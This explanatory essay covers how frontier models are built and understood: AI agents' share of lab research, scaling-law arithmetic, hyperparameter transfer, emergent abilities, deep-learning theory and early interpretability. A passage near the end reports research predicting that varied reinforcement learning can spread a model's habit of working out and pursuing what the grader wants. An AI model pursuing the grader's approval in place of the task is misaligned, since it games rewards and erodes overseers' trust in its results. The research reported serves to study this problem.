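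Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect a change in what they delegate. They also have to check the results closely, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. They still value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and in one internal poll 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to help from an experienced engineer using a 2024 model.

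Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), which reports that poll, also describes where researchers thought the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

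Anthropic gives a similar account in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days.

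Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. In another experiment, agents spent 800 hours working on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

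Ramez Naam thinks results from inside the companies should lower expectations. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has released less detailed data. The companies' figures and his criticism point to the same work as hardest to hand over. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. In OpenAI's records from January to August 2026, agents took part in every stage of research but rarely did the high-level planning.

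Data filters, settings and scoring programs are conventional software, so engineers can read the recipe whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. They can open a file and see what step size an agent picked, but the reasons for the choice are easier to lose. When Claude makes a training program 52 times faster, people can keep the fastest version and its timings, but they learn why it is faster only if they study it. Ai2's swarm of tiny models already worked a little like this, since the team could adopt the data mixture with the best predicted scores without first explaining why it was best.

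With agents, there are far more such choices than a team can follow. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to release. But one researcher there had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

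## What can builders predict before they train a model?

Ai2 worked out Olmo 3's recipe mostly on models smaller than the one it meant to build. This saves money only if results from small models hold for large ones. They hold very well for loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which builders can forecast before a long run starts. Builders are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do, which is what most people would want to know.

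### A worked example

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. The best-known form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those terms shrink. Researchers train many small models, then find the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) that best match the results.

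Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this law in 2022, along with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that they had sized by such methods. Their constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a chart, by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the equation again. The original team then confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The new fit is

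L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.0815. The same steps give 0.0752 for the data term. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. With unlimited weights and data, that probability would rise only to about 16%.

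| Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 | 1× |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0752 | 1.956 | 2× |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0584 | 1.957 | 2× |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.1037 | 0.0584 | 1.979 | 1× |

Doubling either the weights or the text doubles the computing and lowers the loss by less than 0.02. Halving the weights and doubling the text takes the same amount of computing as the original run and raises the loss by 0.005. Companies often accept this slightly higher loss because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people are using it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses about 35 billion weights for any one token and learned from 30 trillion tokens in its main run. That is more than 800 tokens per active weight, compared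 with Chinchilla's 20.

For Chinchilla itself, the constants from 2022 predict a loss of 1.92, close to 1.97. But they also imply that the best ratio for a given budget is about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the new fit implies about 20. Hoffmann's team followed two other methods, which pointed to 20. A mistake from 2020 did more damage. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that builders should increase weights much faster than data, and as a result several early language models had too little training text for their size, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

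### How laboratories use the curve

Marin, an open research project, strictly tested its scaling law by registering a forecast before the run. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing than the run itself. On a loss of 1.97, that error is about 0.004. Doubling Chinchilla's weights would reduce its loss by more than four times that amount, so a forecast this accurate can show whether a larger model is worth the money.

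Laboratories also use scaling laws to choose between designs. Microsoft AI trains each candidate at several sizes, which it calls a ladder, and fits a simpler law that uses total training compute in place of size and data. It then scores the new design by how much compute the old one would need to match its loss, so a score of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more. A different arrangement of the model's experts scored 1.03 when the team measured compute by the number of calculations, but 0.82 when it measured training time, because the calculations ran less efficiently on its chips. The team kept the old arrangement. It wants evidence from several sizes before it changes anything, since many improvements shrink as models grow.

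The standard equation treats every token as new text, but builders often repeat good material, as Ai2 did with its best web pages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) offers an amended law for mixtures that include scarce data. The paper fits the law to the first half of training and tests it on the second. It presents the law as a summary of its training runs, not a derivation of the best mixture from first principles. The law was less accurate for scarce text selected for quality than for scarce text in a particular language or subject.

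A scaling law also holds only for the training recipe it was fitted to. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model (2026) reached the same capabilities as its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. A curve fitted to the old recipe could not have predicted that reduction. A single average over all test text can also hide uneven progress, so Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to track how the gaps between different kinds of text change with scale.

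### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and reach less far. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve, because a success rate cannot rise above 100%:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is its share at the start. R_max is the ceiling the share approaches, and C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of the possible gain. The exponent s sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights. It then trained the model for another 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to the curve.

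That forecast covers a factor of two, compared with Marin's 300, and it came from the same run it predicted. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* therefore ranks such fits well below the pretraining laws, which let a builder predict a model before training it. The ceiling can depend on small engineering details. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, their estimate of R_max rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They also found that some methods that led on a small compute budget fell behind on a large one.

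In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found scaling laws in some settings but argues that none can exist for arbitrary tasks. Even so, Microsoft AI and Meta both report smooth progress, with scores rising by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the amount of computing by a given factor.

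### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Builders also need to choose hyperparameters, such as the step size, before a run they can afford only once. In an ordinary network, the best step size changes with the width (the number of neurons in each layer), so builders can't simply find the best value on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

A neuron in a layer 128 wide adds up 128 products, and one in a layer 1,024 wide adds up 1,024. The usual training methods change every weight by about the same amount per step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. A step of the same size therefore changes the wider neuron's output about eight times as much, and can overshoot as one did at 38 °C in the temperature model.

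In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues proposed corrections called maximal update parametrisation, or muP. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes them for a small model 128 wide, whose best step size was 0.0028. For a model eight times as wide, the builder divides the step size for the large tables of weights between layers by eight, which gives 0.00035. The builder also divides the random starting values in those tables by the square root of eight, about 2.8, because random products partly cancel and their sum grows more slowly than the number of products. Some other weights keep the original step size. With these corrections, the best setting hardly changes as the network gets wider, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) explains why mathematically.

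*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that muP works well even where the assumptions behind it fail. The paper compares 16 variants and traces most of muP's benefit to one correction, a larger step size for the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. An ordinary network with only that change did about as well as muP.

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a related method on a model with 155 billion weights. The builders predicted the model's step size from small runs that used about 1/98 as much computing, then trained it on 10 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They take this as confirmation of their prediction. The stable run shows that the step size was not too large, but only more full-size runs could show that it was the best one.

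Transfer can fail in several known ways. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* applied its settings to a much deeper image-recognition model and a different dataset, and the model's accuracy stalled midway through training. The settings carried over well to wider models of the original depth, which fits a theory that covers only width. Yang's team had warned that settings might not carry over between datasets. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that muP helps mainly early in training, unless builders also adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

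Small models are also harder to tune than large ones. Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings and counted how many came close to the best loss. For a model with 4 million weights, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. The team found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations at each size, but none when they tried only 4 or 16. This may explain why other researchers had concluded that small models are useless for forecasting. Builders can do the long search on small models, where each run takes less than an hour on one GPU. But the team found no reliable formula for how the best settings change with size, and they warn that small errors in a forecast of the loss compound.

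### Which abilities appear

Most people who buy a model care less about its loss than about whether it can write a working program or answer a medical question. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that, as loss fell, performance followed the expected trend on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too widely to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

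The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. On a reading test called CoQA, which of two training datasets seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clear trend in another's. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on models from only two earlier projects, and they say better methods may remove some of the irregularity.

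Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more hopeful. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments and skipped the loss altogether, relating accuracy directly to computing:

−log(Q) = A/C^a

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is the amount of computing used in training. Suppose ten times as much computing halves the left-hand side. A model that scores 6% would score 25% after the first tenfold increase, 50% after the second, 71% after the third and 84% after the fourth. The law is smooth, but the scores stay low for a long time and then climb fast.

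The team used this law to predict scores on 12 well-known tests for models that used up to 6.7 times as much computing as any model in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. This result conflicts with the 39% less than it seems to, because Apple kept the recipe constant, chose popular tests, and left out any run that scored less than five points above chance. Its law can forecast how an ability will grow once it has begun to show, but not whether one will appear in models that still score at chance.

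Loss alone is not enough to predict a model's abilities, since two models can have the same loss and different abilities. Lourie and colleagues accept evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the training data stays the same. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models had the same loss but differed dramatically in ability after a change in the type of data.

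Post-training makes forecasting harder still. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, with the same reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Their maths scores alone would not have predicted this difference.

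### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described abilities as "emergent" if small models lacked them and larger ones had them, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of strict scoring, which can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will produce a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

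Marin's forecasting method depends on Schaeffer's point. Like Ai2 in its ablations, the team tracks the probability of the right answer, which rises smoothly even in small models. It forecasts that probability for a larger model and converts it into a test score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses similar smooth measures within a single training run to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps from the first 80,000.

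But strict scoring does not explain every jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, some models succeeded, others failed badly, and few fell in between. This split remained when the team replaced strict scoring with a smooth measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size, as almost everyone does, would probably see a jump.

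Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the team approximated it with 80 versions of a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They reset the final layers of each version to different random values, then trained it further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some versions learned to give a valid answer, while others almost never gave one. When the team repeated this with a model of 1.5 billion weights, all 80 versions learned to give valid answers.

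In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when its ability jumps. They used five small language models, each trained ten times with different random seeds. All ten versions of the two largest models learned to repeat a sequence, but at different points in training, and some versions of the smaller models never did. The jump came when parts of the attention mechanism began attending to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the jump, it could immediately do most of the task. This evidence suggests that some jumps are real changes inside the model and that their timing is partly due to chance.

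Forecasting can still be possible when luck plays a part. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a rule that predicts, during training, when an ability will appear. The researchers published the rule and then tested it on ten new runs of a wider model than any they had used before. All ten abilities appeared within the predicted intervals. The test was small enough that a rule that was right only three times in four would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all ten right. The rule also works only once a run is under way, and only for an ability that someone has already defined.

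Forecasters can check only the abilities that someone has thought to list. Trott points out that models trained to predict text became sensitive to what a character in a story knows. Scaling laws would have given no one a reason to look for that ability. Soares's remark that people have to run a new model and see is right about unlisted abilities but wrong about the model's loss, which builders can predict before training.

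### A list of features and a delivery date

A company that orders a payroll program begins with a list of what the program must do, including which taxes to calculate and which reports to print. The developers may drop some items or get them wrong, but they know what they are trying to build. They are often badly wrong about when they will finish and what it will cost, because they discover much of the work only after they start.

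The position is almost reversed for a model's final training run. The builders know how many weights and tokens they will use, so they can estimate the time and cost, with an allowance for crashes like those that wasted a fifth of Ai2's computing time. They can also forecast the loss. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called such precise prediction "unusual in the history of software". He added that it helps teams raise many millions of dollars for a model, since they can be reasonably confident of getting something valuable. But builders list most of a model's features after training, when they can test it.

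Even the cost is predictable only for the final training run. According to Lourie and colleagues, experiments now account for most of the expense of developing a model, and a laboratory cannot use a scaling law to predict how many ideas it will have to try before it finds a recipe worth scaling up.

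## Is there a scientific theory of why training works?

Marin forecast a model's loss to within 0.2%, but it used an equation fitted to experiments. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in such an equation from the data and the network's design. Researchers can solve some very simple networks exactly and explain a few measurements on realistic ones, but they cannot derive a large model's behaviour from how it was trained.

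### Networks that can memorise anything

A network is useful only if it generalises, meaning it does well on examples outside its training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment that made this ability hard to explain. The team took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and gave every image a random label. A cat might be labelled a truck, so there was nothing to learn. Networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing. The same networks classified most new images correctly when trained on the true labels.

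Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the limits on what a model can fit. A straight line can't closely fit fifty scattered points, so if a line does fit fifty points closely, the trend is probably real. Mathematicians turned this idea into guarantees that a model's error on new data will be close to its error on training data if the model can represent only a limited range of functions. A network that can reproduce any labels has no such limit, so the guarantee is useless for it. One of Zhang's networks had about 1.6 million weights, or 33 for every training image.

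*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training cannot be limited to a small and simple part of what the network could represent. If it were, the error on training data with random labels would have been high, but it was close to zero. Others credited regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a network from fitting noise. When Zhang's team switched off two of these measures, accuracy on new images fell only from about 89% to 86%.

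Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks the puzzle has an older answer. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that a model can have an enormous range and still generalise, provided that training prefers simple functions and resorts to complicated ones only when the data require them. He points out that other kinds of model can also memorise noise and yet generalise from real data. He also draws on a long-established guarantee that depends on the function training actually found, and not on all the functions it might have found. With 99% confidence,

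error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((0.69K + 4.6) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the trained function in a code fixed beforehand. The formula doesn't include the number of weights. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the function it learned compresses to 10,000 bits. Its error on new images is then at most about 26%. Random labels can't be compressed and take 3.3 bits each, so a function that reproduces them all needs about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The same network design can therefore have a useful guarantee when trained on real labels and none when trained on random ones.

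This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent would tend to find functions with short descriptions. Researchers have shown this tendency precisely only in special cases, and they disagree on which measure of simplicity to use.

### The argument over alchemy

One of Zhang's co-authors, Benjamin Recht, was involved in the best-known dispute over how much the field understands. In December 2017 he and Ali Rahimi, then at Google, received an award at the main machine-learning conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. He said alchemists had made real advances in metalworking and glass but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy might be good enough for photo-sharing services. But machine learning was beginning to affect health care and public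 debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on knowledge that people had checked. One of his examples was a model that stopped working after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that inventions had usually come before the theory that explained them, as the telescope and the steam engine did. He also thought this attitude had done harm before, when researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

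Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede much of Rahimi's complaint. They write that people still find training methods largely by trial and error, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that work on large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they expect this to change, because they think training is hard to explain due to its complexity, not because it is hidden from view. Astronomers had to infer the laws of planetary motion from observations, whereas people who train a network wrote the rule that updates its weights and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another, and that nobody has a simple description of the data.

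Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like the physics of gases, it would describe averages over many parts and would not follow each part separately. They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Very large networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity.
- A few overall measurements follow simple laws, scaling laws among them.
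- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, which is how muP carries settings from a small model to a large one.
- Networks that people built and trained in different ways often turn out alike.

The work on infinitely large networks led researchers to distinguish "lazy" from "rich" training. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to copy a network of three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 30, training was lazy: the loss fell, but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, training was rich, and the weights grew and lined up with the three neurons of the small network. Mathematicians can calculate the result of lazy training, in which many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output. But a lazy network does not develop new internal features, so the calculation often overestimates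 how much data a real network needs.

They argue that different networks turn out alike, and cite image generators with different designs that drew almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, but this finding is less secure because newer work shows that it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

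### A network simple enough to solve

A deep linear network has several layers but no bends between them, so its layers multiply out to a single straight-line rule. The smallest one has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b times its input. Suppose the right multiplier is s. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is

loss = ½(s − ab)²

At each step, gradient descent raises a by the step size times b(s − ab), and raises b by the step size times a(s − ab). Each weight therefore moves at a speed that depends on the other. If both start near zero, both barely move at first. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product w = ab follows an equation that biologists use for a population with limited food:

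dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

Here t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The solution, starting from a small value w₀, is

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The product stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at s. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that much larger linear networks can follow the same equation. The relation between inputs and outputs in a dataset splits into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish. Under certain starting conditions, the network learns each pattern independently, according to its own copy of the equation. With a step size of 0.001 and w₀ = 0.001 (the one-layer network starts from zero), the time it takes to learn half of a pattern depends on its strength as follows.

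| Strength of pattern | Steps with one layer | Steps with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 690 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 690 | 3,500 |
| 0.03 | 690 | 56,000 |

A network with one layer learns every pattern at the same rate, but a network with two layers learns the strong patterns first. When it has learned 90% of the pattern of strength 3, it has learned only 3% of the pattern of strength 1. This order results from multiplying two weights together, and nobody programmed it. The order may also help to explain generalisation, since the real regularities in a dataset are often strong patterns and the noise is often spread over weak ones. In Rahimi's talk, gradient descent seemed to stall on a two-layer linear network, and the last row of the table shows how a weak pattern can cause this.

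Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so linear networks are a good guide to this behaviour. Simon and colleagues list finding a solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear as the first of their ten open problems, because the few that exist each cover a special case.

### Training at the edge of stability

The step size offers a second result that researchers can follow in detail. It depends on sharpness, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in the most strongly curved direction. Where the loss is a simple parabola in that direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by

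1 − (step size × sharpness)

If the sharpness is less than 2 divided by the step size, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and the weights approach the bottom. If the sharpness is above that limit, each step takes the weights past the bottom to a point further away on the other side.

The temperature model shows both cases. On the single pair 10 °C and 50 °F, the sharpness is 2 × (10² + 1) = 202. A step size of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.798, so the first step reduced the error from 50 degrees to 39.9. On the pair 38 °C and 100 °F, the sharpness is 2,890, above the limit of 2,000. The factor is −1.89, so an error of 100 degrees became an error of 189 in the other direction, and it would keep growing with further steps.

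In a neural network, the sharpness changes as the weights change. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes, using the whole dataset for every step. Each time, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2 divided by the step size, then stayed at or just above that value, which the team called the edge of stability. On a parabola, sharpness above that value would make the weights diverge, but in these networks the loss kept falling over the long run.

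The network with two weights helps to show why. Let s = 1, so that any a and b whose product is 1 are a perfect solution. The sharpness at a solution is a² + b². With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so the solution a = 5, b = 0.2 is too sharp, at 25.04. Starting just beside it, at b = 0.21, the product overshoots by more at every step, and the error grows from 0.05 to about 4.1 in twelve steps. But the overshooting also changes the balance between the weights. Each step multiplies the difference between a² and b² by

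1 − (step size × error)²

The difference hardly changes when the errors are tiny, but large errors shrink it and move the weights towards solutions where a and b are closer in size and the sharpness is lower. After another five steps the error is down to 0.07. The instability has moved the weights to a region where the sharpness is low enough for that step size to work, and they settle near a = 3.57 and b = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 12.8.

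In this example the sharpness drops well below the limit and stays there, because training has nothing left to fit. In a realistic network, training keeps pushing the sharpness up while the oscillations push it down, so it hovers near the limit. In 2022, Alex Damian and colleagues worked out the downward push for networks in general. Researchers understand the upward push much less well. They can prove that it happens in deep linear networks, but they can't predict how strong it will be in a realistic network.

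By 2025, Cohen and colleagues could describe the whole path of the weights as a smooth descent with a penalty on sharpness, and their predictions closely matched real training runs. This is the kind of knowledge Rahimi had asked for, and it concerns a setting that every builder has to choose. The theory applies most fully to training that uses all the data at every step. Large language models learn from small batches, with more elaborate update rules such as Adam and Muon, and researchers have only partly extended the theory to these methods. They do not know why Adam and Muon work better than plain gradient descent on language models.

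### How far a theory could reach

Sceptics point out that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the networks most worth explaining are recent, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Sceptics also object that language models are too complicated, and Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their best example is muP, though it supports them only in part. They acknowledge that its mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why muP works so well at practical sizes.

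Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. No learning method can generalise from completely arbitrary data, as the random labels showed, so any explanation of why training works has to include something about the world the data came from. Text and images have regularities in common. In many languages, for instance, word frequencies follow a similar curve. But nobody has a mathematical description of text that could be put into a network's equations to derive the exponents of a scaling law.

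Some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues doubted that AI would do this alone, and added that people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI. Their forecast may become outdated sooner than their other answers, since OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks without help.

The objection most relevant to whether AI is "grown" is that people care about how a model behaves, which is far removed from averages over its weights. Simon and colleagues agree that the two are far apart. They compare their own subject to physics, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect a theory to solve all ten of their open problems within a decade, but even then, Amodei's question of why a model chose one word over another would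 mostly be left to the study of internal mechanisms.

### What reinforcement learning selects

Most of this theory concerns training on a fixed set of examples, but some regularities have appeared in reinforcement learning too. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights into patterns of different strength, much as Saxe did for linear networks. In 13 language models, the strongest pattern alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew in a straight line as training went on. They could therefore stop training early and extrapolate the remaining changes, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

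*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also describes learning in stages, in a simulated agent that learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the trials and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it always headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The agent's results and the complexity of its strategy increased in steps, at the same times. Anyone who tested it only with cheese in the corner could easily have mistaken the second stage for the third.

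A newer line of work borrows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Suppose a model gives half of its answers in a confident tone. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 50% of its hesitant answers, and the reward depends only on being correct. If training copied the correct answers and discarded the others, the confident share would rise from 50% to 30/55, or 54.5%. After ten such rounds, with the same success rates, it would be 86%, although nobody had rewarded confidence. In its simplest form, Price's equation is

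change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. Here it is 0.025, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.55 gives the same rise of 4.5 points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea on a very small artificial model, which chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The researchers rewarded actions for their quality and gave them a second trait that did not affect the reward. During training, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative.

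The same process could spread traits developers do not want. Until now, most arguments about which traits training will favour have been qualitative, so people who disagreed had little to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Apollo hopes it will help developers identify which pressure is spreading a bad trait and remove the cause.

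The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, training on more kinds of task favours strategies that work on all of them. A habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every task, while a trick for one programming test earns it only on that test. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in how common this reasoning is at the start, the variety needed for it to take over grows by a roughly constant factor. Developers who want a model to be good at many things have a strong reason to add variety. If the prediction holds for large models, this would also make the model more likely to pursue the grader's approval.

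## Can anyone read what a trained model computes?

People can have a model's weights without understanding what they do. Interpretability researchers have explained many parts of large models, but nobody has yet explained a whole one.

The closest familiar task is reverse-engineering a compiled program, the comparison Olah uses. A security analyst who has a suspicious program but no source code still has plenty of information to work from. The chip's manual lists the effect of every instruction. The program must call the operating system to open a file or send data, and the analyst can search for those calls. For any given input, most of the code doesn't run, and jump instructions mark where the program can branch. A person also planned the program, so its parts usually have separate purposes.

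Researchers know the effect of each operation in a neural network just as exactly, but almost all the operations are multiplications and additions. Apart from the choice of experts in a model like Kimi K3, few of them are identifiable as decisions. Nobody planned the parts, so they may not have separate functions. But experiments are easy, because researchers can change any number in the middle of a calculation, let the model finish, and see how the output differs. The most convincing results in the field come from experiments of this kind.

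### Looking for a known concept

As a model processes a token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. With many interpretability methods, researchers try to work out what information the list contains partway through.

The simplest is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with a model of three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activations, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction for "cat". To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching cat number and adds up the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.56 + 0 + 0.14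 = 0.70, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.15. The researcher can then detect texts about cats by setting a cut-off between those two totals.

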